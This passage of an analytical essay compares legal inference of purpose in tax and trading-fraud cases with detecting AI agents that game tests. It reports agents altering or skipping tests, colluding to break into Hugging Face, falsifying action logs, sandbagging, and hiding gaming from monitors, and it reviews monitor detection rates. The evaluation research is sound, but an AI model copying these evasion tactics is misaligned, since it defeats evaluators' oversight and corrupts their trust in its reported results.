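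Karvonen and colleagues point out that claims about a model's beliefs often contain a hidden counterfactual. If a developer reports that a model bypassed its permissions because it considered this legitimate, the report is reassuring only if the model would have respected them had it believed otherwise. The best check is to rerun the model with the bypass clearly forbidden, but they warn that designing a change that isolates the supposed cause is often difficult.

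### A tendency and a single act

Courts decide why a particular taxpayer made an arrangement, while repeated runs measure how often a model does something. Suppose an agent alters the parking test in 30 of 100 runs when its score depends on that test, and in 10 of 100 when its score does not. If the two versions differ in no other relevant way, and we ignore chance variation, making the score depend on the test increases the number of alterations.

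An evaluator may also have an action record from last week in which the agent altered the test. No more than 10 of the 30 alterations would have happened without the advantage, because only 10 in 100 runs contain one when it is absent. At least 20 of the 30 therefore depended on it:

minimum share due to the advantage = (30 − 10) ÷ 30 ≈ 67%

Without other evidence, the probability that last week's alteration depended on the advantage is at least two in three. This is a useful starting point, and more than the judges in *PepsiCo* had, but it leaves up to one chance in three that the agent would have altered the test anyway. More runs would make the percentages more precise but would not show whether last week's alteration depended on the advantage.

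The estimate also holds only if the evaluator can still run the same model on the same files. To judge last week's run, she needs facts from that run's record, such as whether the agent had opened the tariff.

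## How far courts rely on plans, emails and testimony

Judges rarely have to infer purpose from conduct alone. Most of the tax cases described so far also involved letters, brochures, board papers or witnesses, and courts have used such material even where the law required them to ignore what the taxpayer was thinking.

Australian courts set private motive aside, but they can still use documents to infer purpose. In *Hart*, the High Court relied heavily on the lender's brochures, which, unlike a borrower's account of his feelings, were evidence of what the arrangement was and how its designer expected it to work. Courts can also give weight to the absence of evidence, as the dissenting judges did in *PepsiCo*.

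American judges read promoters' material too, including Merrill Lynch's proposal to Colgate. Such papers are hard to ignore because the 2010 statute requires a transaction to have a substantial purpose apart from tax.

British courts go further in cases about company loans, where they hear directors explain why the company borrowed. A company can normally deduct the interest it pays, except to the extent that the interest is attributable to an "unallowable purpose", which includes tax avoidance if that was a main purpose of taking part in the loan. The courts treat this purpose as subjective, and since a company acts through people, they usually look at the purposes of its directors.

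### A truthful director and a tax purpose

*BlackRock HoldCo 5 LLC v HMRC* (Falk, 2024), a Court of Appeal judgment, describes how the American investment group BlackRock bought the US business of Barclays Global Investors in 2009. BlackRock paid about $2.25 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in its own shares. It passed nearly all of this down a chain of three new American companies, LLC4, LLC5 and LLC6, and LLC6 made the purchase.

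LLC5 was run from London, so it was taxable in Britain. LLC4 funded it with share capital and $4 billion of loans. LLC5 passed the money and shares to LLC6 in return for preference shares, which entitled it to nearly all of LLC6's dividends but only 10% of the votes. The interest on the loans produced British tax deductions, which LLC5 gave to other companies in the group without charge. The loans did not count for American tax purposes.

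LLC5's four directors met for about 45 minutes on 30 November 2009, the day before the purchase closed. BlackRock's regional head of tax advised them to judge the loans without considering any British tax advantage, since LLC5 itself would not benefit from it. The chairman, Richard Kushel, testified that he had followed this advice and that the loans would have gone ahead even if the tax advantage had disappeared at the last minute. The first tribunal to hear the case found him truthful.

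The Court of Appeal accepted his evidence and still held that saving tax was a main purpose of the loans. Falk thought the directors had properly considered whether the loans were good for LLC5, and that the loans were good for it because the expected dividends comfortably exceeded the interest. But this did not explain why LLC5 was borrowing at all. The accountants Ernst & Young had proposed a British company because of Britain's generous rules on interest. BlackRock then had to redesign the structure, partly because American regulators might object to a British resident controlling a US bank. The directors' briefings had been largely about tax, and LLC5 had no other function.

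A person can therefore have a purpose without consciously thinking about it. The idea comes from an earlier case about a barrister who claimed a tax deduction for the dark clothes she wore in court. She had thought only of her profession's dress rules when she bought them, but the House of Lords held that she must also have intended to be warm and decently dressed.

This reasoning could attribute a tax purpose to almost any business loan, since almost all of them bring tax relief. The first tribunal had treated the relief as a purpose because it followed inevitably from the loans, but Falk rejected that inference. She cited the House of Lords' example of a doctor who flies to the South of France to treat a patient. He will enjoy his week there, but that may be only an effect of the trip rather than its purpose.

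Kushel was probably right about what would have happened if the tax advantage had disappeared at the end of November, but by then the plan was complete and nobody could sensibly change it. If the advantage had been missing at the design stage, LLC5 would never have borrowed the money. An evaluator who reruns an AI agent without an incentive also has to choose carefully when to remove it. If she tells the agent just before its last step that the score no longer counts, it may finish the same way simply because it has already built its solution around the test.

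### Candid emails and a staged board meeting

In *BlackRock*, the documents supported what a diagram of the companies already suggested. They were more important in Newey (2024), in *JTI Acquisition Company (2011) Limited v The Commissioners for HMRC*, another Court of Appeal judgment. Joy Global, an American maker of mining equipment, agreed on 13 May 2011 to buy a Texan manufacturer, LeTourneau, for $1.1 billion. On 2 June, the accountancy firm Deloitte presented a nine-step plan under which a new British company would make the purchase and borrow $550 million within the group to help pay for it. The following weeks produced a revealing set of papers:

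| 2011 | Document or event |
|---|---|
| 3 June | The head of tax emails the finance chief that the first full year's British tax saving will be about 13 times Deloitte's fee |
| 7 June | The head of tax sends the future directors a schedule projecting a saving of $6.325 million a year |
| 8 June | A British group accountant writes that this seems to be "solely for tax planning" |
| 10 June | A member of the tax department asks a colleague to leave the schedule out of the directors' board papers |
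| 16 June | The group's chief executive asks the directors to ignore any benefit to the wider group |
| 20 June | The directors approve the purchase and the loan |

The first tribunal trusted the emails from early June and was unimpressed by the later papers. It found that Deloitte had arranged the chief executive's letter to make the directors appear free to decide, and that someone had removed the schedule to hide the tax motive. Michael Olsen, the group's finance chief and one of the directors, testified about other reasons for the loan, but the tribunal found his evidence "vague, elusive" and unconvincing. He accepted that removing the schedule had made no difference, because he had already read it.

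The Court of Appeal upheld the tribunal's decision. Newey reasoned that the directors knew the group had adopted the plan for tax reasons, and that they wanted the company to play its part in it.

Joy Global's transactions alone would have left more doubt than those in *BlackRock*. Its British company really bought LeTourneau and needed money to pay for it, so the loan looked much like an ordinary acquisition loan. The order of events was suspicious, because the group had committed to the purchase nearly three weeks before Deloitte presented the plan. But a group can have commercial reasons to change the buyer, and it was mainly the emails that made such reasons hard to believe.

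The value of a document that suggests an innocent purpose depends on the evidence around it. In both cases, the directors received advice to ignore the tax advantage. Falk thought this advice had a sound reason, since the advantage would not go to LLC5. The tribunal in Joy Global's case treated similar advice as part of a pretence, because the surrounding papers showed people concealing what the directors already knew.

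Newey acknowledged that a different tribunal might also have found a commercial purpose for the loan. Tax Journal's *No joy for JTIAC* criticises the court for apparently extending the rule further after *BlackRock*. HMRC, the British tax authority, has been less cautious. Its *Court of Appeal decisions in unallowable purpose cases* (2025), a letter to companies it was investigating, describes the principles as having "broad application".

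### The intent behind a trading program

*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), a decision of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned a commodities trader who used automatic programs to place and cancel orders within fractions of a second. A jury convicted him of fraud and of "spoofing", which American law defines as placing an order to buy or sell with the intent to cancel it before anyone can trade on it.

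In one sequence, Coscia's program offered to sell five copper contracts slightly above the market price. It then placed much larger orders to buy at rising prices just below that price, which made demand seem to be growing. Once the five contracts had sold, the program placed orders to sell 184 contracts, drove the price down and bought five contracts back slightly more cheaply. It then cancelled the large orders. The sequence took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks in 2011, Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million.

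To prove spoofing, prosecutors had to show that he already intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. The order records contained striking contrasts:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
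| Share open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of large orders from other high-frequency traders |

His average order, large and small together, was also about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 2.6.

Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. If so, a cancelled order is almost worthless as evidence. About 99.9% of his large orders in Chicago went unfilled, so the likelihood ratio for a single unfilled order is about 0.999 ÷ 0.98, or 1.02. The contrast between his large and small orders is much better evidence, because general market conditions would affect both. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally use orders of roughly the same size, with one cancellation rate. The contrast is still not conclusive, because orders placed further from the market price are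 also less likely to trade.

Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy" and that the large orders were meant to pump the market. The programs cancelled a large order if another trader took part of it, if the small order on the other side filled completely, or after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. These rules were set before the programs sent any orders, so they were direct evidence of a plan to cancel.

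Coscia was asked before the trial why only the large orders had such rules. He replied that this was just how the program worked and that he hadn't given it much thought. At the trial, he said that cancelling obviously reduced his risk, which might explain why he avoided filling the large orders but not why he placed them. He had also said that he noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other, which comes close to admitting that he placed the large orders to help fill the small ones.

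The appeals court asked whether a rational jury could have convicted on all the evidence, so it did not have to decide whether the statistics would have been enough without Park's testimony. It noted that no single item necessarily proved spoofing. The records alone would probably have shown that the plan was to cancel nearly every large order. With precise timestamps, investigators could have reconstructed some of Park's rules by checking whether large orders were cancelled whenever a small one filled. It is less certain that this would have persuaded a jury beyond reasonable doubt, because Coscia could have given another reason for the design with no programmer to contradict him.

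The court could treat the program's rules as Coscia's own intentions because he had ordered them from Park, a programmer. An evaluator of a trained AI agent has no equivalent of Park, because the agent's developers choose its training tasks and rewards but nobody writes the rule that makes it alter a particular test. The agent's reasoning trace is often the closest thing to a design document for a single run.

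### Traces as papers, explanations as testimony

A reasoning trace resembles a document written at the time of the events, because the model produces it while working out what to do. Courts give such documents the most weight when the writer needed them to be accurate and wasn't writing for a judge. Joy Global's head of tax sent his estimate to a colleague who had to decide whether Deloitte's fee was worth paying, so he had little reason to invent a tax motive.

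A model's trace can be assessed in a similar way. If the model works out how to fool a test and its next commands follow that plan, the plan is good evidence of what the commands were for. A sentence about wanting to help the user is weaker evidence, because the model could have taken the same actions without it. The trace is also weaker evidence if the model has learned that monitors read it, much as the chief executive's letter was weaker evidence because it was written partly for the tax authority. OpenAI's findings about GPT-6 Astra's control over its reasoning make this a practical concern.

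An incriminating trace should therefore carry more weight than an innocent one. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of gaming runs contain an explicit plan to exploit the test, and 1% of honest runs contain something that looks like one. Finding such a plan multiplies the odds of gaming by 40. Finding none multiplies them by 60 ÷ 99, or about 0.6, so a clean trace is only weak evidence that the agent was honest.

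An agent's later explanation of its actions resembles testimony but lacks some of its strengths. A witness may remember something that no document records, and can face prosecution for lying. A language model questioned after a run generates a new answer from whatever record it can see. If that record no longer includes its reasoning, the model has to interpret its actions from the outside, as the evaluator does.

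Human witnesses, too, sometimes infer what they did from the record instead of remembering it. Kushel testified roughly ten years after LLC5's board meeting and could not recall the details. He said he had no reason to think he had ignored the advice recorded in the minutes. His answer was honest, but a judge could have drawn the same inference from the minutes.

An evaluator can question an agent far more extensively than a barrister can question a director, for instance by asking a hundred copies the same question. If they all give the same answer, that may mean only that the model tends to explain such actions that way. An explanation the agent gives after acting is more useful as a hypothesis, which the evaluator can test by changing the task and running it again.

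### What the Hugging Face agents were trying to achieve

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had been working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

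Agents facing a difficult test broke into a company that hosts datasets. Judging by their actions alone, they presumably wanted the answers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI's early account also said that its agents had broken in to steal solutions.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the automatic scorer worked. They had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' original reasoning.

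Much of their case depends on the agents already knowing how to generate the correct flag for any task. The agents had worked this out within hours of setting up their message board on 8 July, and they did not begin attacking Hugging Face until 11 July, so a list of correct flags would have been of little use to them.

The agents held back these flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag too early, and sometimes warned newcomers not to look. Many could not get a flag legitimately because mistakes in the test made their tasks impossible. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.

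The agents were wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so the generated flags would have passed. This makes the agents' purpose especially hard to infer without knowing what they believed about the rules. An investigator who knew only how the scorer worked would see that the agents could already get full marks, and might conclude that they had attacked Hugging Face for some reason other than raising their scores.

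The agents' messages, as well as their reasoning traces, were evidence of that belief. One agent told another that the board could produce the flags but could not use them because of the strict scorer. Such messages are part of the action record and resemble the emails between Joy Global's staff. An investigator with all the messages but no reasoning traces might therefore have reached much the same conclusion. The traces added evidence of what individual agents knew. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway.

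The difference between stealing answers and studying the scorer hardly affects whether the agents were gaming the test, since either way they were seeking a pass they had not earned. It matters more for prevention. Moving the answers to a safer place would not have stopped agents that could already generate them, while taking out the impossible tasks might have removed much of the reason for the attack.

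Wijk and colleagues are rightly cautious about the finding. They spent six days at OpenAI, and the transcripts were so long that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although they say it redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

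The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, and some succeeded in making it show a different command from the one they had run. Roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. An evaluator who distrusts an agent's reasoning and relies on its actions instead still needs a log that the agent cannot alter.

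## How well monitors detect gaming from actions alone

Wijk and colleagues could read the Hugging Face agents' reasoning, but most outside evaluators have to work without access to agents' reasoning. Several studies have measured how much worse monitors do without it, usually by giving a monitor the same runs with and without the reasoning and counting how many gaming runs it catches each time.

### Two ways to score a monitor

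A monitor usually gives each run a suspicion score, such as a number from 0 to 1. One measure of the monitor's performance is its AUC, the chance that it scores a random gaming run above a random honest one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gets 1. Suppose a monitor gives two gaming runs 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest runs 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The gaming run has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

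An evaluator who has to act on the scores also needs a threshold above which she will investigate a run. A common choice is the score that only 5% of honest runs exceed. The share of gaming runs above that threshold is the detection rate at 5% false alarms. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false alarm rate of about 5% while evaluating a new model.

A monitor can have a high AUC and still catch few gaming runs at a 5% false positive rate. A gaming run that outscores 94% of honest runs adds almost as much to the AUC as one that outscores all of them, but the monitor misses it if the threshold is set to flag only the top 5% of honest runs.

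### What a monitor loses without the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025) describes using GPT-4o to monitor one of OpenAI's most advanced models, which was newer and stronger than GPT-4o, during training. The model in training had to add features to programs so that all the tests passed. It found two ways to avoid the tests, ending the test run early and making the tests skip themselves, and was soon using them on nearly every kind of task.

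| | Actions only | Actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Caught when the agent ended the run early | 40% | 93% |
| Caught when the agent skipped tests | 80% | 97% |
| Caught overall | 60% | 95% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 81% | 77% |

Both tricks left fixed phrases in the code, so the misses could be counted afterwards with a simple text search. That makes the labels reliable, but it limits the result to two crude and very common kinds of gaming. The last row is also a low estimate for both monitors. They were looking for any misbehaviour, but the labels covered only these two tricks, so correctly flagging a third counted as a mistake.

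*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of gaming. It includes 331 command-line tasks whose automatic checks an agent can pass without doing the work as intended. The dataset has 3,632 gaming runs and 2,352 honest ones, from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the most common kind of gaming, the agent wrote a program that passed every test but contained no real logic.

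The researchers prepared three versions of each gaming run: the original, one in which a language model had reworded the agent's text to remove explicit references to gaming, and one that kept only the agent's commands and their results. GPT-5.4 then scored every version.

| Version of the gaming runs | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Average score of gaming runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
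| Reworded reasoning | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| No reasoning | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

The AUC falls only slightly, but the number of gaming runs caught drops from about 2,990 to about 1,600. The monitor still gives most of the stripped runs high suspicion scores, but many no longer score above the threshold, which is set to flag the highest-scoring 5% of honest runs.

The drop in the monitor's performance depended on which model had done the gaming. Without the agent's reasoning, the monitor's AUC was 0.95 for runs by GPT-5.4 and 0.88 for runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Bercovich and colleagues suggest that some models game in ways that show more clearly in their actions. When the researchers reworded the reasoning, the monitor's performance fell most where the agent had followed the letter of its instructions or used a method far simpler than the task called for, both of which can look like honest work.

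### Which comparison is fair

The drop from 82% to 44% overstates the value of reasoning. The agents in these runs gamed because the researchers had told them to look for ways past the checks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that the monitor could still see that instruction in the original version. The instruction made gaming so easy to detect that a program counting words in the first two entries of each record could reach an AUC of about 0.97, as high as GPT-5.4's. The researchers removed the instruction from the other two versions, so the fairer comparison is between 62% with reasoning and 44% without.

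Belenky and colleagues found that in 34% of the reworded runs, the agent still mentioned that someone had assigned it to find weaknesses. They removed these runs and had GPT-5.4 score a sample of the rest, using the published instructions for the monitor. It caught 71% of the gaming runs at a 5% false alarm rate. That is higher than the earlier 62%, so the leftover hints probably hadn't inflated that figure much. But the sample had only 219 honest runs, so the threshold depended on about 11 of them, and the procedure may have differed from the original in other ways.

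I expect this monitor's true detection rate to be below 44%. The honest runs have the same average score, 0.1777, in all three versions, which indicates that the researchers removed reasoning only from the gaming runs. The monitor therefore saw explanations in the honest runs but only lists of commands in the gaming runs, and the missing text may have made the gaming runs easier to identify. An evaluator without access to reasoning would see only commands in both. Honest runs would probably then look somewhat more suspicious, and the threshold for flagging a run would have to rise. Nobody has published a comparison with reasoning removed from both.

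### A small monitor trained on actions

GPT-5.4 had no special training for this job, so its result might reflect the monitor more than the evidence in the actions. Belenky and colleagues trained their own monitor on the same dataset. It has about 14 million parameters, small enough to train on a laptop, and by their rough estimate it costs about one ten-thousandth as much per run as GPT-5.4. They tested it on 690 runs from tasks that were not in its training data.

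| Small monitor | AUC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with reasoning | 0.95 | 83% |
| Trained with reasoning, tested without | 0.62 | 9% |
| Trained and tested without reasoning | 0.76 | 23% |

The middle row mostly reflects the removal of text the monitor had learned to rely on. The last row is a better test of how much actions alone reveal about gaming. Its AUC of 0.76 is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The monitor did almost as well (0.72) when the researchers compared only runs on the same task, so it had learned something about conduct and not just which tasks are easy to game.

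The 23% is not directly comparable with GPT-5.4's 44%, because the small monitor has far less programming knowledge and was tested on a harder set of honest runs. These included runs in which the agent was told to game but either solved the task properly or failed. Such runs can also raise false alarms in a monitor that reads text. GPT-5.4 gave them a median suspicion score of 0.94, against 0.05 for ordinary honest runs, apparently because the agents discussed the instruction in their reasoning.

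In the gaming runs that the small monitor caught, the agent had often searched for or inspected the task's checking scripts. In the runs it missed, the agent mostly listed, opened and searched files, as any programmer does at the start of a job. Those actions can look the same whether or not the agent is gaming the task, just as the family trust in Lord Denning's example can look the same whether or not it was set up to avoid tax.

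Adding this actions-only monitor to the one that could read the agent's reasoning helped very little. In a subset with 167 gaming runs, the monitor with access to reasoning caught 143. The actions-only monitor caught 74, including only 7 that the other had missed, and wrongly flagged 43 honest runs that the other had cleared.

### Where reasoning made less difference

Monitors do better on other datasets. METR's MALT, released in October 2025, contains 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, the agent tried to get round the rules of its task without being prompted to. The best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUC of 0.96 and caught 87% of the gaming at a 5% false alarm rate. Hiding the agents' reasoning from the monitors made little difference to these results.

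It did make a difference for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR's explanation is that gaming has to appear somewhere in what the agent does, usually in the code it submits, whereas an agent that sandbags may leave only a poor answer. This fits OpenAI's view that monitors reading only actions will struggle with sandbagging.

MALT's result on gaming should be read with some caution because the comparison rests on the few gaming runs that had visible reasoning. These runs are also likely to be easier to recognise than those nobody noticed, since METR found the gaming by looking for abnormal scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack". Even so, some monitors missed plain cases. One gave a suspicion score of 0 to an agent that had tampered with the clock used to time its program, and praised its legitimate improvements.

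Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, found that the effect of reasoning depends on the monitor. They combined gaming examples from eleven public datasets and tested monitors on up to 5,021 responses from six of them:

| Monitor | AUC with reasoning | AUC without reasoning | AUC with reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
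| GPT-5 Nano | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

Removing the reasoning helped Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, perhaps because long, plausible explanations easily distracted it. The removal hurt Qwen 3.5 Flash, the strongest of the three, and had no measurable effect on GPT-5 Nano. The first row comes from a larger set of responses than the other two, so figures can be compared only within a row.

The experiment can't establish that actions are much better evidence than reasoning, although the last column seems to suggest it. GPT-4o, which wrote the largest group of responses, does not produce separate reasoning. For those responses, a monitor limited to reasoning had almost nothing to read, and removing the reasoning withheld no information. The averages therefore probably understate the value of reasoning where it exists.

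Most of the responses were also single answers rather than records of an agent at work. Two of the datasets, MALT and a collection of coding runs called TRACE, contain such records. On these two datasets, the four strongest monitors with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the rest, and the share of gaming they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in length, subject and labelling, so Quan and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Still, a monitor's high average across all kinds of responses is a poor guide to how it will perform on records of an agent's actions.

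### Failed attempts and finished files

A monitor's performance also depends on which runs its designers use as examples of gaming. An agent may tamper with one test and still fail because of another. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a monitor that has learned from successful gaming would recognise a failed attempt like this. Theаnalysis used 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had up to three rounds to solve programming problems. The model could edit the tests in some runs but not in others.

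They trained each monitor twice, once to recognise any attempt at a shortcut and once to recognise only attempts that fooled the tests. The table gives the AUC for ranking attempts above honest runs on the same problem, where the agent could edit the tests:

| Monitor | What it reads | Trained on all attempts | Trained on successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the code and tests | Finished files | 0.99 | 0.25 |
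| CodeBERT, a small language model for code | Finished files | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Word frequencies | Finished files | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| HackTrace, scoring as the agent writes | Internal states | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| HackTrace, rereading the files | Internal states | 0.998 | 0.13 |

An AUC of 0.25 is worse than guessing. Given an attempt and an honest run, the monitor would usually rate the honest run as more suspicious. This is probably because only 294 of the 11,003 attempts on problems with editable tests succeeded, so a monitor trained to flag successes was given the other 10,709 as examples of acceptable conduct. On problems with locked tests, where most attempts succeeded, performance fell much less.

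An outside evaluator could use only the first three monitors in the table. The other two, like the gradient method described earlier, need the internal states that the model computes while it writes or reads. In this experiment, outsiders were at almost no disadvantage. Across both kinds of problem, the monitor using features of the finished files had an AUC of 0.985, and HackTrace's best monitor using only the states from the original run had 0.987, a difference that chance could easily explain. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave 0.997.

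However, the task was unusually favourable to monitors that read files. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98% of the shortcuts involved editing them, and checking only for an edit gave an AUC of 0.92. The labels came from another language model that judged the finished files, so the monitors were predicting a judgement based on much the same evidence. The monitors were also trained and tested on the same agent. Detection would be harder with an unfamiliar agent that ran a hundred varied commands.

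### Agents that train against a monitor

Developers can use a monitor's score as a penalty in training, which gives the agent an incentive to change whatever the monitor reads. Baker and colleagues rewarded an agent only if it passed the tests and a monitor found nothing wrong in its reasoning. The agent gamed less, but still often, and the monitor caught almost none of the remaining gaming. The agent would discuss sensible repairs in its reasoning and then alter a test. Baker and colleagues note that such simple gaming could succeed only because the monitor did not check the actions.

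Monitors that read an agent's output can fail in the same way. When Jiang and colleagues based the penalty on word frequencies, the monitor's AUC on the agent's passing runs fell from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent had learned to take shortcuts with few comments in the code, and 339 of 344 shortcuts escaped detection. A penalty based on the fuller set of code and test features held up over the same period, with an AUC of 0.98. An agent that games a task by altering a test can leave out comments but must still change the test, so an evaluator should prefer evidence that the agent has to produce to gain the advantage.

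### How many flags would be correct

As with the tax office's circular flows, how often a flag is right depends partly on the base rate, which here means how common gaming is among the runs an evaluator checks:

share of flags that are correct = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of runs that contain gaming, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose she checks 10,000 runs and 1% of them, or 100, contain gaming. A monitor with Terminal Wrench's actions-only rate catches 44. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest runs, which is 495. Only 44 of its 539 flags are correct, or about 8%. The following table repeats the calculation for other detection rates, always with 5% false alarms:

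| Detection rate | Correct flags if 1% of runs are gaming | Correct flags if 10% of runs are gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (small monitor, actions only) | 23 of 518 (4%) | 230 of 680 (34%) |
| 44% (GPT-5.4, actions only) | 44 of 539 (8%) | 440 of 890 (49%) |
| 62% (GPT-5.4, reworded reasoning) | 62 of 557 (11%) | 620 of 1,070 (58%) |
| 82% (GPT-5.4, original reasoning) | 82 of 577 (14%) | 820 of 1,270 (65%) |

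When gaming is rare, about six out of seven flags from even the best monitor in the table are wrong. Raising the rate of gaming from 1% to 10% increases the share of correct flags far more than showing the monitor the agent's reasoning does. A flag from the actions-only monitor has a likelihood ratio (the measure applied earlier to courts) of 44 ÷ 5, or 8.8. That is useful evidence, but too weak to make gaming likely when the prior odds are 1 to 99.

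When gaming is rare, a clean result is also weak evidence that a run is honest. At a base rate of 1%, the actions-only monitor leaves 9,461 runs unflagged, and 56 of them contain gaming. A clean result therefore raises the probability that a run is honest only from 99% to 99.4%.

Realistic base rates of gaming vary widely. Bercovich and colleagues prompted the gaming, so their figures cannot supply one, and METR warns that the proportions in MALT reflect how it chose the runs. Jiang and colleagues offer a better indication because, although most of their runs used prompts that encouraged shortcuts, they also tried more neutral wording. With that wording, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 0.9% of runs when the tests were locked and 19.5% when it could edit them. If a monitor caught 44% of the shortcut runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the others in both settings, about 7% of its flags would be correct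 with locked tests and 68% with editable ones. An evaluator who knows what the agent could change can therefore estimate much better how likely a flag is to be correct.

She can also raise the threshold to reduce false alarms. If 1% of runs are gaming and the monitor catches 44% of them, its false alarm rate must be about 0.44% for half of its flags to be correct. But a higher threshold catches less gaming, and the actions-only results above don't show how much the monitor would still catch. HackTrace's combined monitor, which needs internal states, caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false alarm rate. If 1% of runs were gaming, it would still raise one false flag for every correct one.

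A threshold set on one group of runs may flag a different share of honest runs in another. Jiang and colleagues set several monitors to flag 1% of honest runs in their main test. When the agent could edit the tests and had the more neutral prompt, the same thresholds flagged between 1.5% and 3% of honest runs, nearly all of them sincere attempts that had failed. The honest runs in Terminal Wrench were all successful, so its 5% may understate the share of honest runs flagged for an agent that often fails.

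Monitors are still useful for narrowing down which runs to investigate. In the example with 1% gaming, the actions-only monitor flags 539 of 10,000 runs, and a flagged run is about eight times as likely as a random run to contain gaming. The evaluator can then undo edits, change the task or restart the agent in the flagged runs, since a flag alone is not enough to conclude that a run contains gaming.

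### What the labels record

All these detection rates measure agreement with labels that record what an agent did. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases in code, METR's reviewers looked for attempts to break a task's rules, and Jiang and colleagues had a language model classify finished files. Jiang and colleagues' classifications seem reliable. A second language model agreed with the first on 96% of the runs they compared, and a human reviewer, with some help from a language model, agreed with 97% of a smaller sample. However, these checks covered only whether an agent altered a test, not why it did so.

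In one experiment, Baker and colleagues counted a run as cheating if the program passed all the tests but failed at least one after they reversed the agent's changes to the tests. The run in which the agent altered the parking test would meet that definition whether the agent did so because it had misread the tariff or to get the score.

The agents' reasons in the other datasets are often known, and they are not the ones an evaluator would worry about. The agents in Terminal Wrench looked for ways past the checks because they were instructed to. In HackTrace's runs with locked tests, the original prompt said that a program could simply recognise the example inputs and print the expected answers. The agent did this or something similar in about 22% of the test runs, and each of those runs is labelled as a shortcut. It is doubtful that this was gaming by the definition used here, because the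 designer had expressly allowed it.

A monitor can learn to find such runs very accurately without learning to tell whether the agent was following instructions, making a mistake or deliberately seeking a score it hadn't earned. Testing whether it can tell these apart would require pairs of runs with the same actions but different reasons. If the actions were identical, a monitor that saw only the actions would have to give both runs the same score.

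## Why a purpose to gain an advantage does not prove abuse

An evaluator who could prove that an agent acted to raise its score would still have to decide whether the designer objected to its method. Similarly, a court that finds that a taxpayer meant to save tax must still decide whether the legislature objected to the method. For example, someone who puts money into a retirement account to save tax does not abuse the law, because the legislature created the account so that people would use it.

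The actor's aim and the rule-maker's wishes can combine in four ways:

| | The rule-maker meant to allow the advantage | The rule-maker did not |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor aimed at it** | A saver opens a retirement account to reduce her tax | Alder, the furniture maker, deducts a research payment that returns to its lender |
| **The actor did not aim at it** | An employee's tax falls because he has had a child | A farmer escapes a land tax through a drafting mistake he has never heard of |

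A circular flow or an inserted step is mainly evidence about the actor's aim. A court has to interpret the rule to find out what the rule-maker wanted. In a case like Alder's, the same facts can help answer both questions, because a payment that leaves no money for research can hardly serve a deduction meant to encourage it. In other cases, a court can be certain that the actor aimed to gain a tax advantage and still find no abuse.

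### A circular lease that the court allowed

The transaction in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005) had nearly every suspicious feature described so far. Canada Trustco, a mortgage lender, earned a lot of taxable income from leasing. It wanted more capital cost allowance, a deduction that spreads the cost of business equipment over several years. On 17 December 1996, the parties put the following plan into effect:

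1. Canada Trustco bought a fleet of trailers from Transamerica Leasing for $120 million, their market value. It borrowed $97.4 million of this from the Royal Bank.
2. It leased the trailers to Maple Assets, an English company owned by a charitable trust. A Royal Bank subsidiary was the trustee.
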